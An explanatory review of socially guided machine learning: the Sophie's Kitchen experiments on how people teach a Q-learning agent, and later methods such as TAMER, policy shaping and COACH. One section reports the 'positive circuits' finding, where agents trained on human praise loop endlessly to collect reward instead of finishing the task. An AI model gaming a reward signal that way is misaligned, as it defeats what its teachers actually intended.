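# Socially guided machine learning: how human teachers shape learning agents

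## The research programme and the Sophie's Kitchen game

Socially guided machine learning is a research programme in artificial intelligence and robotics that studies how machines can learn new tasks from ordinary people. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal developed it at the MIT Media Lab in the mid-2000s. They started from the problem that designers cannot give a household robot in advance all the knowledge it will need. The people who live with the robot will therefore have to teach it, and most of them will know nothing about machine learning. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, the doctoral thesis that set out the programme, Thomaz (2006) asked what these teachers try to communicate when they teach a machine and how the machine should change to suit them.

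People take part in all machine learning, but they are usually experts. Thomaz points out that the designer of a learning system collects the data, chooses which features of the world the system will take in, defines the measure of success, splits hard tasks into easier ones and decides when training should stop. A person at home can do none of this but has long practice in teaching other people. The programme's central hypothesis was that a machine would learn better if it could use that practice.

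### The game

The programme's best-known experiments used Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which the player, acting as teacher, trains a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie is an agent, a program that chooses actions and learns from their results. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) give the game's rules in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*.

The kitchen holds five objects: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The flour, eggs and spoon never change. The bowl can be empty or can hold flour, eggs, both, or the mixed batter, and the tray can be empty or can hold batter or a baked cake. Each object is at one of four locations: the shelf, the table, the oven or Sophie's hands. Sophie stands at the shelf, the table or the oven, which form a ring. It has four kinds of action. It can go left or right to the next place, pick up an object where it stands, put down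 the object it holds, or use the object it holds on another object in the same place. It can hold only one object at a time. Using the eggs on the bowl, for instance, puts eggs in the bowl.

A state describes the whole kitchen at one moment: where Sophie stands, where each object is, and what the bowl and tray contain. If Sophie holds at most one object at a time, the five objects can be arranged in 648 ways. Multiplying this by her three positions and the fifteen combinations of bowl and tray contents gives at most 29,160 states. Not every combination is legal, and Thomaz and colleagues estimate that the task has on the order of 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

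A trial starts with Sophie and all five objects at the shelf. To succeed, Sophie has to put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Many sequences of actions achieve this. One that Thomaz describes takes 28 actions, because Sophie carries each object to the table separately and goes back for the next. Some mistakes end the trial at once. For example, if Sophie puts the eggs in the oven, it reaches a "disaster" state, receives a reward of −1 and returns to the starting state.

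A reward is a number indicating how good the agent's last step was. The game automatically issues the −1 for a disaster and a penalty of −0.04 in every state short of the goal, which favours short recipes. The teacher adds other rewards with the mouse, dragging up to make a green box for a positive reward or down to make a red box for a negative one. Releasing the button sends Sophie a number between −1 and 1 that matches the box. The teacher can do this at any time. Sophie does not wait for a reward, but a slight delay while the game animates each action leaves time to respond. If several rewards arrive during one step, only the latest counts. The instructions ruled out any other contact, so players could not tell Sophie what to do or act on its behalf.

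A teacher can attach a reward to an object by clicking on the object while giving the reward. The instructions presented this as a way to tell Sophie what the message is about, but the learning algorithm ignores the object and treats the reward like any other. The feature existed only to inform the researchers. The clicks record something of what the teacher had in mind, and Thomaz wanted to test whether people prefer to comment on a particular thing instead of the whole situation.

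### How Sophie learns

Sophie is a reinforcement learner. It tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward in the long run. In this way it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Sophie uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Thomaz and colleagues chose because researchers understand it well and could apply lessons from the game to other reinforcement learners.

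Q-learning keeps one number, the Q-value, for every pair of a state and an action. The Q-value is an estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action in that state. At each step Sophie chooses an action with the help of its current Q-values, carries it out, registers any reward, and then corrects the Q-value of the action it has just taken:

Q[s,a] ← Q[s,a] + α(r + γ max Q[s′,a′] − Q[s,a])

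Here s is the state in which Sophie acted, a is the action, r is the reward that followed and s′ is the resulting state. The term max Q[s′,a′] is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′, so it estimates the best Sophie can do from there on. The discount factor γ, which is 0.75 in the game, sets how much that future value counts relative to the immediate reward. The bracket is the gap between the step's value, calculated from the reward and the discounted future value, and Sophie's previous estimate. The learning rate α is 0.3, so each update closes 30% of that gap.

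Suppose all Q-values are zero, Sophie uses the eggs on the bowl, and the teacher sends a reward of 1. Ignoring the built-in step penalty, the new value of that action is 0 + 0.3(1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3. Value also spreads backwards. If Sophie later takes a step that leads to the state in which she used the eggs, and the teacher sends nothing, that step still gains 0.3(0 + 0.75 × 0.3 − 0) = 0.0675 because it leads to a state where a good action is available. Over many repetitions, a chain of 28 actions can acquire value from its end towards its beginning.

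Accounts of the game differ slightly on how Sophie picks its actions. Thomaz and colleagues write that Sophie chooses at random among the actions whose Q-values are within a set bound of the highest, while in the thesis the random choice is weighted by Q-value. In both versions, Sophie acts at random when all the Q-values are equal.

Whatever its value, a teacher's reward updates the value of a, an action that Sophie has already finished. The formula has no place for a comment on what Sophie should do next. The teacher also sees no immediate effect. Thomaz and Breazeal point out in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an article that shares the thesis's title, that a reward affects Sophie's choices only when Sophie returns to the same state, which can take a very long time. A person who has just sent a large red box may well think that Sophie hasn't noticed it.

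### The assumption in earlier trainable agents

Before Thomaz and Breazeal's work, people had already controlled the rewards of a learning agent called Cobot. It was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community whose members talk and act by typing commands. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes how the agent could act unprompted, for example by raising a topic, introducing two users or starting a word game, and how users could train it with two commands, reward and punish. Cobot also treated a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. Between May and October 2000 it took 63,123 of these unprompted actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. The algorithm credited each signal to Cobot's current action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones, as reinforcement learners ordinarily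 do.

Cobot learned to match the tastes of users with clear preferences. It also answered users who addressed it, but those answers were not part of the learning process. When a user rewarded an answer, the reward was credited to Cobot's last unprompted action instead. Isbell and colleagues noticed this problem and treated such rewards as noise.

Other researchers borrowed from animal trainers. *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (2002) combined reinforcement learning with insights from animal training to teach animated characters, and the patent *Training of autonomous robots* adapts clicker training to AIBO, Sony's robot dog. A dog trainer first pairs a click with a treat until the dog learns that the click means a treat is coming, and then clicks whenever the dog gets a little closer to the desired behaviour. For AIBO, the inventors used the word "good" as the click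 and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" as the treat. When the robot detects "good", it tries behaviours similar to the one it has just performed. When it detects "Bravo", it stores the behaviour, along with any command word the trainer then gives. This is closer to steering than Cobot's commands are, since a series of "good" signals can lead the robot to a dance it would almost never perform unprompted, but the trainer is still judging what the robot has already done.

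Thomaz and colleagues pointed out that the designers behind most of this work modelled human input as "indistinguishable from any other feedback coming from the environment" and assumed that people would use the signal to judge past actions, as the algorithm requires. This assumption lets a designer connect an existing algorithm's reward to a button and change nothing else. But in the usual formulation of reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed function of what happens in the world, so the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. A human teacher, by contrast, watches the learner, forms an opinion of it and may change tactics.

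Finding out whether people give the kind of signal an algorithm expects requires studying people, but Thomaz found that researchers had tested very few of the earlier systems on everyday users. Sophie's Kitchen tests this by giving players the single reward channel that the algorithm calls for and recording how they use it. Players used it for a good deal besides judging past actions.

### Teacher and learner as one system

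The programme's alternative was to design for how well the teacher and learner perform together. A learning algorithm that does well on its own may do badly with a person, who has limited patience and sends ambiguous messages. A small change in the machine's behaviour may also help the same person teach better. Thomaz therefore wanted designers to study the learner's input and output, and how they affect each other during a lesson.

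The model for this was a child learning from an adult. Developmental psychologists use the term scaffolding for when an adult breaks a new skill into manageable steps and gives the child enough support to do what it could not do alone. Much of this help comes before the child acts, as when a parent puts the right object within reach or looks towards it. The child shows attention or confusion, and the adult adjusts the lesson in response. Infants can take turns with an adult by the age of two months, and in studies that Thomaz cites, the infant controls the pace. The analogy assumes that the teacher wants to help, which is reasonable for someone training a household robot but less so for strangers in a chat room.

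Thomaz and Breazeal took the idea of guidance from the adult's side of this exchange. They defined guidance as a message about what the agent should do next, and distinguished it from feedback, which judges what the agent has just done. They proposed that feedback would still correct the Q-values after an action, while guidance would influence the choice of action beforehand. They took the idea of transparency from the child's side, meaning behaviour that shows the teacher what the agent is considering or unsure of. If a robot looks at the bowl and then at the tray before it moves, the teacher can see which options it is considering and has time to step in.

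Children also explore when no adult is around, and Thomaz wanted machines to do the same. According to the thesis, existing systems fixed the teacher's involvement at one level. Some learned nothing without a person, and others explored almost entirely alone and made little use of a teacher's help. Thomaz described a range from guidance to exploration and built three systems at different points along it, two of them on Leonardo, a humanoid robot with a highly expressive face and body.

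The system nearest the guidance end learned through conversation. When a person asks for a task that Leonardo does not know, the robot shrugs and looks confused, and the person can then explain the steps. Leonardo works out the goal of each step by comparing the world before and after it. If pressing a button turned on its light, the goal is to have the light on, and the robot later skips the step if the light is already on. If nothing changed, the robot records the action itself as the goal. A version of Sophie's Kitchen with an added guidance channel sat towards the other end, since Sophie keeps experimenting whether or not the teacher intervenes. The third system gave Leonardo internal drives that kept it exploring and practising alone, and let anyone present direct that exploration.

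Designers of machines that can learn from both sources of experience must still decide how much human help the machines should require. A learner that depends on guidance needs a teacher who is present and willing, while exploring alone takes time because the learner has to make its own mistakes. Thomaz and Cakmak (2009), at the Georgia Institute of Technology, still treated the right level of human guidance as an open design question three years after the thesis.

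## Experiments on how people teach

How much help a machine should ask for depends partly on what help people give when nobody has explained the learning algorithm to them. To study this, Thomaz and colleagues had 18 people train Sophie in the laboratory using only the reward channel. They recruited the players by email from the MIT campus and asked them to keep going until they believed Sophie could bake the cake alone, or until they wanted to stop. An experimenter then tested Sophie, and the players' pay depended partly on how well it did. Only one player failed to teach the task.

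The sample was small and did not quite match the public the programme was meant for. Players rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average (standard deviation 2.3) on a scale from 1 (no experience) to 7 (very experienced), which the researchers considered above average. A software error also cut four sessions short on the first day. The figures on overall use of rewards include those sessions, but some other analyses cover only the 13 players who finished the whole task.

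### Rewards for actions not yet taken

The game recorded which object, if any, a player clicked on when sending a reward. A player who is judging past actions should click on the object that Sophie has just used. For eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of the clicks were on that object. In interviews, many players said they had clicked on objects to show Sophie what to use next or what to leave alone. Others had never understood how Sophie used the clicks, so a mismatch between the click and the last object does not prove that a player was trying to guide Sophie.

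Thomaz therefore looked for a clearer sign, which was a positive reward for the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf and Sophie was facing it. Sophie has not yet done anything useful with an empty bowl on the shelf, so praising it makes sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such anticipatory rewards, which are rewards for an action that the agent has not yet taken.

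The test is more convincing for the bowl than for the tray. Thomaz argues that such a state occurs in a good sequence of actions only at the start, but in the thesis's 28-action recipe, Sophie returns to the shelf for the flour, the eggs and the spoon while the empty tray is still there. A player who clicked on the tray at one of those moments may have been praising the turn towards the shelf. The instructions may also have encouraged guidance. They called the messages feedback but explained a click on an object as "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about", which players could easily read as an invitation to point. Given the interviews, guidance is still the most likely explanation for most of these rewards. It is less clear how often people would try to guide an agent if they had only a plain reward button.

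Q-learning credits an anticipatory reward to the wrong action. Suppose all Q-values are zero and Sophie, standing empty-handed at the table, turns to the shelf, where the bowl is. The teacher clicks on the bowl and sends a reward of 1, meaning "pick up the bowl". Q-learning credits the turn, because it is the last action Sophie completed, and raises its value from 0 to 0.3, ignoring the small step penalty. Picking up the bowl and every other action at the shelf still have a value of 0, so Sophie chooses among them at random.

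This mistake does little damage, since Sophie has to visit the shelf anyway. It would be worse if Sophie had just put the bowl back on the shelf and the teacher wanted Sophie to pick it up again. The same reward would then raise the value of putting the bowl down, so the next time Sophie stood at the shelf holding the bowl, it would tend to put the bowl down instead of carrying it to the table.

### More praise than criticism

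On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counted against what Thomaz and colleagues had first suspected, that Sophie was earning more praise as it improved. This report uses "positive skew" to mean the tendency to give more positive than negative feedback, even to an agent that performs badly. Positive skew is a problem for a learner that treats every reward as a measurement, because a green box sent just to be encouraging still raises the value of whatever Sophie did last.

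Thomaz and colleagues suggested that players treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement. People may feel bad about punishing Sophie, and several players said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, players may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie seemed to ignore them. Its delayed response is more noticeable after a red box, when the teacher expects it to stop what it is doing.

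The game's design may have added to the skew. The game automatically sent Sophie a negative message after every disaster, so players had less need to send their own. Anticipatory rewards probably contributed too, since a player who wants Sophie to pick up the bowl will naturally send a green box. The first study could not separate these causes.

### Teachers who change their tactics

Players rewarded the agent more often over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to tire of giving feedback, as earlier work with Cobot suggested they would. Players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, with a standard deviation of 0.18. By the third quarter, many were giving about one reward per action or more.

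The researchers attribute this to players gradually working out how Sophie learns. Many described Sophie as a "stage" learner that made large improvements all at once. Q-learning does look like this from outside, because much of what Sophie learns in one trial shows only when it starts again and returns to the same states. Players said they gave more rewards once they realised that their feedback was helping. This evidence comes from informal interviews, and Sophie's improvement may also have given players more to praise. Whatever the cause, the timing is unhelpful, because a reinforcement learner gains more from early rewards than from late ones.

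Clicks on objects, by contrast, became less common. Many players tried them at first and then stopped, and in interviews they said that the clicks "did not seem to be working". The algorithm did ignore the object, which players had not been told but had discovered by watching Sophie.

In both cases, Sophie's behaviour helped change how people taught it. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) derived three changes to the algorithm from the study: a separate channel for guidance, behaviour that makes the learner's state visible, and a quicker response to errors. Later experiments tested each change.

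### A separate channel for guidance

In the new version of the game, players could right-click on an object to draw a yellow square on it, which told Sophie to pay attention to that object. The left mouse button still sent rewards, but players could no longer attach them to objects. Before each action, Sophie waited 1.5 seconds for guidance. If guidance arrived, Sophie picked at random from the available actions that involved the object. Otherwise it chose according to its Q-values, as before.

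The formula for updating Q-values stays the same. In the earlier example, the teacher would put the yellow square on the bowl, Sophie would pick the bowl up, and a reward of 1 would raise the value of picking it up to 0.3.

Thomaz compared 11 players who had the guidance channel with 17 who could give only feedback. Players with guidance averaged 14.6 training trials and 368 actions, compared with 28.5 trials and 816 actions for those without it. Thomaz also trained Sophie personally, ten times with guidance and ten times without, giving one reward after every action and, in the guidance sessions, a guidance message at every opportunity. These expert sessions used a shorter version of the task that left out the stirring, among other things, so only the relative changes can be compared with the players' results.

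| Average per training session | Players, feedback only | Players, with guidance | Expert, feedback only | Expert, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training trials | 28.5 | 14.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Actions | 816 | 368 | 151.5 | 92.6 |
| Failed trials | 18.9 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Failed trials before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Different states visited | 124.4 | 62.7 | 43.5 | 25.9 |

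Guidance also kept Sophie closer to the recipe. Thomaz classed a state as "good" if it was on a route to the goal that never loops back on itself and is at most 25% longer than the shortest route. Sophie spent 72.4% of its time in good states with guidance and 60.3% without.

Guidance reduced ordinary players' trials by 49% and actions by 55%, but the expert's by only 30% and 39%, although Thomaz presents the expert's results as the best that guidance could achieve in theory. Only the counts of failed trials fell further for the expert, by 48% compared with 38% in total and by 45% compared with 41% before the first success. A plausible reason for the expert's smaller gains in trials and actions is that the expert was already giving the algorithm the kind of feedback it was designed for, so guidance had less to correct. Ordinary players without a guidance channel tend to send guidance through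 the reward channel, where it corrupts the Q-values. A second channel lets them steer Sophie and may also keep guidance out of their rewards, though the experiment did not measure this effect separately.

The comparison between players has some weaknesses. Thomaz recruited the guidance group after the comparison group instead of assigning players at random. The guidance version also added a 1.5-second pause before each action, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time to think. All the tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only differences in the predicted direction. This halves the p-values that two-tailed tests would give, but the differences remain significant when the p-values are doubled.

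The kitchen also suits this kind of guidance unusually well. When Sophie stands at the shelf with empty hands, the only thing it can do with the bowl is pick it up, so pointing to the bowl specifies the action. In a task with many possible actions for each object, the same message would narrow the choice much less.

### Showing the teacher where help is needed

A teacher with a guidance channel still has to guess when Sophie needs guidance, so Thomaz had Sophie look at the objects it might act on next. Before each action, the algorithm finds all the actions whose Q-values are within a set bound of the highest, and Sophie looks for one second at the object each of them involves. Sophie looks at just one object if one action is clearly the best, but if several are about equally good, it looks from one object to the next, and the teacher can see both that there is no clear best action and what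 the options are.

Thomaz tested this in an online version of the game, with players recruited through MIT mailing lists and Craigslist. The task was easier than in the laboratory because there was no bowl or spoon, and Sophie only had to put the tray on the table, add eggs and flour, and put the tray in the oven. The game randomly assigned players to different versions, and roughly fifty took part in this comparison. All of them could give guidance, but only some saw Sophie look around.

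When Sophie looked around, players gave 48% of their guidance at moments when it had three or more roughly equal options, compared with 36% when it didn't look around. The share they gave at moments with three or fewer options was 79% when Sophie looked around and 85% when it didn't. Thomaz counted moments with exactly three options in both categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

People gave more of their guidance when Sophie was uncertain, but the evidence that they were reading its gaze is weaker than it looks. Sophie looks at each object for a second, so it waits longer when it has more options, whereas the wait in the version without gaze is always the same. Players may have given more guidance at uncertain moments partly because they had more time. The rise from 36% to 48% has a one-tailed p-value of .027, and the two-tailed equivalent of about .054 would narrowly miss the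 usual .05 threshold. The comparison also measured only when people gave guidance, not whether Sophie learned faster as a result.

Thomaz also tested nonverbal cues on the robot Leonardo. Eighteen people taught it the names of three buttons and had it switch them on, but only nine of them saw it shift its gaze and shrug in confusion. The average time was 105 seconds with these cues and 176 without, which was not a significant difference (p = .082). In the few sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 seconds with the cues and 293 without (p = .008).

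### Reversing a mistake

The remaining change concerned negative feedback. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that people use praise to tell the learner that an action was good, but use criticism to tell it that the action was bad and, usually, that it should do something about the result. Standard Q-learning uses only the judgement of the action. It lowers one Q-value, and the agent continues from whatever state the mistake left it in.

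In the modified game, Sophie reverses its last action if possible after any reward below −0.25. It first updates the Q-value in the normal way. Then it turns back if it has just turned, puts down what it has just picked up, or picks up what it has just put down. Using one object on another cannot be reversed, so in that case Sophie chooses its next action as usual. For example, if Sophie turns to the oven with the eggs in its hands and the teacher sends a large red box, Sophie now turns away again, whereas the original version might have put the eggs in the oven.

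Thomaz tested this with 97 online players, again on the shorter task. The average number of failures fell from 6.94 to 4.37, and the number before the first success fell from 6.4 to 3.87. Sophie reached its first success after 165 actions instead of 209. The total number of actions fell from 256 to 224, but players varied so much that this difference was not significant (p = .095), even with a one-tailed test. The experiment therefore does not establish that reversing mistakes shortened training as a whole. Thomaz stresses the drop in failures because a real robot may not survive many of them. A real robot will also make more mistakes that it cannot reverse, and this rule does not help with those.

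Undoing an action is sometimes the wrong response to criticism. When Leonardo has carried out a task and the teacher says "not quite", the robot keeps what it has done and waits for the teacher to supply the missing steps. A "no" can mean "undo that" or "you haven't finished", and in these systems the designers decided in advance which meaning to assume.

Thomaz and colleagues had also hoped that players would balance positive and negative feedback more evenly if Sophie visibly responded to criticism. If players had stopped sending red boxes because Sophie seemed to ignore them, they should send more once Sophie reacted. For the 97 players, Thomaz reported how well Sophie learned but not how the balance of rewards changed, so the results do not test this explanation of positive skew.

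In *Teachable robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) returned to how human rewards differ from the signal that reinforcement learning expects. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary, one experiment let players reward Sophie itself, separately from what was happening in the kitchen, and this evened out the amounts of positive and negative feedback. One would expect this result if players moved their encouragement to the new channel, so it supports the view that some of the extra praise was encouragement. MacQuarrie gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. A separate channel is also more practical than correcting for the skew afterwards, because the teacher marks which messages are encouragement and the algorithm does not have to infer it.

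## Later algorithms for learning from live human feedback

Most later researchers kept a plain positive or negative signal, rather than adding a separate button for encouragement, and changed how the algorithm interprets it. They agreed with Thomaz and Breazeal that human feedback is not an ordinary reward, but disagreed with each other about what it is.

### A verdict to predict

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which treats feedback as a full judgment of what the agent has just done. An ordinary reinforcement learner has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a reward, because the reward may come only at the end of the task. An attentive teacher has already considered where an action will lead, and responds almost at once. Knox and Stone concluded that the agent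 can just learn which actions the teacher approves of, without adding up future rewards.

A TAMER agent keeps a model that predicts the teacher's feedback for each action in each state. When feedback arrives, the agent compares it with the prediction and moves the prediction part of the way towards the feedback. If the model predicted 0.2 and the teacher sends 1, the error is 0.8, and closing a tenth of the gap raises the prediction to 0.28. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest predicted feedback. The model uses features of the state, so what it learns in one state also applies to similar ones, whereas Sophie had to learn about each state separately. If the teacher sends nothing, the agent leaves the model unchanged, since the teacher may have looked away or finished.

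Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and after two practice runs their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. An earlier learner needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but learned nothing in their first 500 games. Nineteen people trained a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it had enough momentum to reach the top. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action, so TAMER spread each piece of feedback over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. At first, these agents did better on average than a standard reinforcement learner, which caught up after about five attempts. The four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

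Knox and Stone contrast TAMER with Thomaz and Breazeal's agent, Sophie, because Sophie adds the teacher's rewards to the game's own and tries to maximise the discounted total. Both algorithms, however, assign anticipatory rewards to the wrong action.

### Why adding up praise is dangerous

Positive skew gives designers a strong reason not to add up future feedback. Suppose an agent can go round in a loop while an encouraging teacher gives it average feedback of 0.5 per step. An agent with discount factor γ values the loop at 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 2 with Sophie's discount factor of 0.75. If finishing the task earns a reward of 1 and ends the trial, the agent gets more discounted reward by never finishing. At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth 50, and at γ = 1 its value is infinite, which is more than any finite final reward. TAMER in effect sets γ to 0, which makes the loop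 worth 0.5 and finishing worth 1.

Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They found that of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris teachers gave more positive reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

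The researchers then took the feedback models of the 19 people who had trained the simulated car and used each as the reward for an agent that adds up future rewards. At γ = 1, the car never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed with any of the 19 models, which is the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. Knox and Stone watched the agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and all five went round in circles. With every model, the agent collected more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the learning algorithm was working as designed even though the car didn't do what the teacher wanted.

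These teachers had trained agents that looked only at immediate feedback, and might have taught a more far-sighted agent differently. So in a second experiment, people trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested. Knox and Stone randomly assigned online volunteers to one of five discount factors, with seven to ten people in each group after exclusions, and had them teach a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares. Agents with γ = 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than those with γ = 0.9 (p = .0325) or γ = 1 (p = .0006). After training, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one loop with a positive total.

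Results did not differ significantly between discount factors of γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 (p = .44), the latter being close to the value in Sophie's Kitchen. With ten people in one group and eight in the other, the test could have missed moderate harm from the higher value, but nearly all of Sophie's first players had managed to teach the task. Sophie's low discount factor probably limited the risk of loops. Cobot's designers had also used 0.7, while designers who write the reward themselves seldom go below 0.9. Knox and Stone first pointed out that everyone working with human rewards had discounted the future unusually heavily.

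The grid experiment also suggests that teachers' skew toward positive reward depends partly on the learner. At discount factors of 0.99 and above, most teachers gave more negative than positive reward. One teacher in the 0.9 group said that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked, whereas some of Sophie's players may have concluded the opposite.

If the agent ignores future rewards, the teacher has to approve or correct every kind of step and cannot just tell the agent what the goal is. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found a way to avoid this in the grid task. When the agent reached the goal, they sent it back to the start and let it keep counting rewards, so reaching the goal no longer ended them. The route to the goal then became a loop too, and the agent could learn to prefer it if the teacher rewarded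 it most. Performance was generally high at every discount factor below 1. They also found evidence that far-sighted agents could learn where the goal was and not just which steps to take, which helps if something later blocks the usual route.

This solution relied on an agent that knew the layout of the grid and updated the value of every square about 40 times per step. When Knox and Stone instead had the agent update mainly the squares near it, as Q-learning does, positive skew caused trouble again. No agent can keep the value of every state up to date in a large task, so the problem remains for the tasks where looking ahead would help most.

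### A label that may be wrong

Policy shaping starts from the possibility that the teacher makes mistakes. Shane Griffith and others, including Thomaz and Cobot's co-designer Charles Isbell, introduced it in 2013. The method takes each message as a label that says whether an action was right or wrong, and assumes that the teacher labels correctly with probability C. If Δ is the number of positive labels minus the number of negative ones for an action in a given state, the probability that the action is right is:

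C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two positive labels, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Two negative labels give 0.06, and no labels give 0.5. If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing, and the result is 0.5 for any set of labels.

The agent also runs Q-learning on rewards from the environment, which gives each action a second probability. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose Q-learning gives one action a probability of 0.3 and the only alternative 0.7. If the teacher has praised the first action twice and said nothing about the second, the products are 0.28 and 0.35, and the first action's probability rises to about 0.45. The teacher's feedback influences the choice of action but doesn't change the Q-values, so the agent cannot build up value by repeating a loop of praised actions. If the teacher praises all the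 actions in a state equally, the praise cancels out.

Positive skew can still mislead the agent. The formula uses the same value of C for praise and criticism, but if people often praise poor actions and rarely criticise good ones, criticism is better evidence than praise. The formula also treats errors as independent, but a teacher who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again.

Griffith and his co-authors tested the method only with a simulated teacher. Two years later, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested it with 26 volunteers in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. Thomaz was again an author, and the paper cites her work with Breazeal as evidence that people break the assumptions of reinforcement learning. The volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key to label an action correct and another to label it bad. The researchers then gave these labels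 to agents that played 1,000 games each. On one board, the average score was 462 with human labels, 444 with labels from a simulated teacher and 426 with no teacher. On a harder board, the scores were 413, 372 and 354.

The human teachers did better because they accepted several good strategies, while the simulated teacher was based on a single winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong. The simulated teacher is therefore a weak benchmark, but the improvement over learning without a teacher supports the method. Because everyone judged the same recordings, the experiment provides little evidence about teachers who adjust to a live learner.

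Volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of the actions. Cederborg and colleagues found that agents learned better when they interpreted this silence as "good" rather than "bad", even when the researchers had told volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence as a sign it could have done better. But the recorded play was better than random, and labelling every action good also worked better than labelling every action bad. The result may therefore reflect the quality of the recordings as much as what people mean by silence. A beginner like Sophie makes many more poor moves, so treating silence as approval could harm its learning.

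### A comparison with the agent's usual behaviour

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) conclude that evaluative feedback works best as communication about an action's value. A learner who treats feedback as information should be able to keep the lesson when the feedback stops. In their example, a toddler is struggling to open a box, and her mother encourages her and then leaves. The child carries on until the box opens, which makes sense if she took the encouragement to mean "you are on the right track", but not if she was only trying to get more of it. Ho and colleagues call the results of letting people train reward-maximising machines "spectacularly disappointing" and cite Cobot, although Cobot did learn some users' preferences.

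Mark Ho had already tested the idea with Michael Littman and others in a 2015 behavioural study, *Teaching with rewards and punishments*. If people taught by reinforcement, they would have to choose rewards so that a learner who maximised their total behaved correctly. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) cite the study among evidence that treating human feedback as reward often leads to unintended behaviour and to loops that a learner can repeat to collect more reward. This suggests that people mean their feedback as a comment on each action, though teachers might also create such loops by accident.

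MacGlashan and colleagues wanted to know what people compare an action with when they give feedback on it. TAMER and policy shaping both assume that feedback on an action does not depend on how the agent currently behaves. Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009 that teachers raise their standards as the agent improves, but had not tested this.

In the 2017 experiment, people recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through a garden. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, the bad dog walked through the garden, the alright dog took a long way round and the good dog took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the alright dog's route. People gave feedback after each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average feedback for the first step of the third round was 9.8 for dogs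 that had been bad, −18.3 for dogs that had been alright and −10.8 for dogs that had been good.

The same step earned praise or criticism depending on what the dog had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in the same state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average value of the agent's actions in that state, weighted by how often it chooses each. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent almost always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the agent almost always takes the best one, the middle action's advantage is about −1. The best action's advantage falls from about 2 to about 0 as the agent adopts it, so the teacher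 can gradually stop praising it.

The experiment shows that feedback depends on the agent's behaviour, but its results fit the formula less well. Dogs that were alright and stayed alright have an advantage of about zero, yet they received the lowest average score. The formula predicts the harshest criticism for good dogs that got worse, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of the dogs that stayed alright. People may have been comparing the dog with the improvement they expected from training.

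MacGlashan and colleagues built the advantage reading into an algorithm called COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. COACH changes the policy to make the recent action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the size of the feedback, and leaves the policy unchanged when the teacher is silent. The teacher replaces the critic, the component of an actor-critic learner that normally estimates whether an action went better than expected. If the feedback matches the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve.

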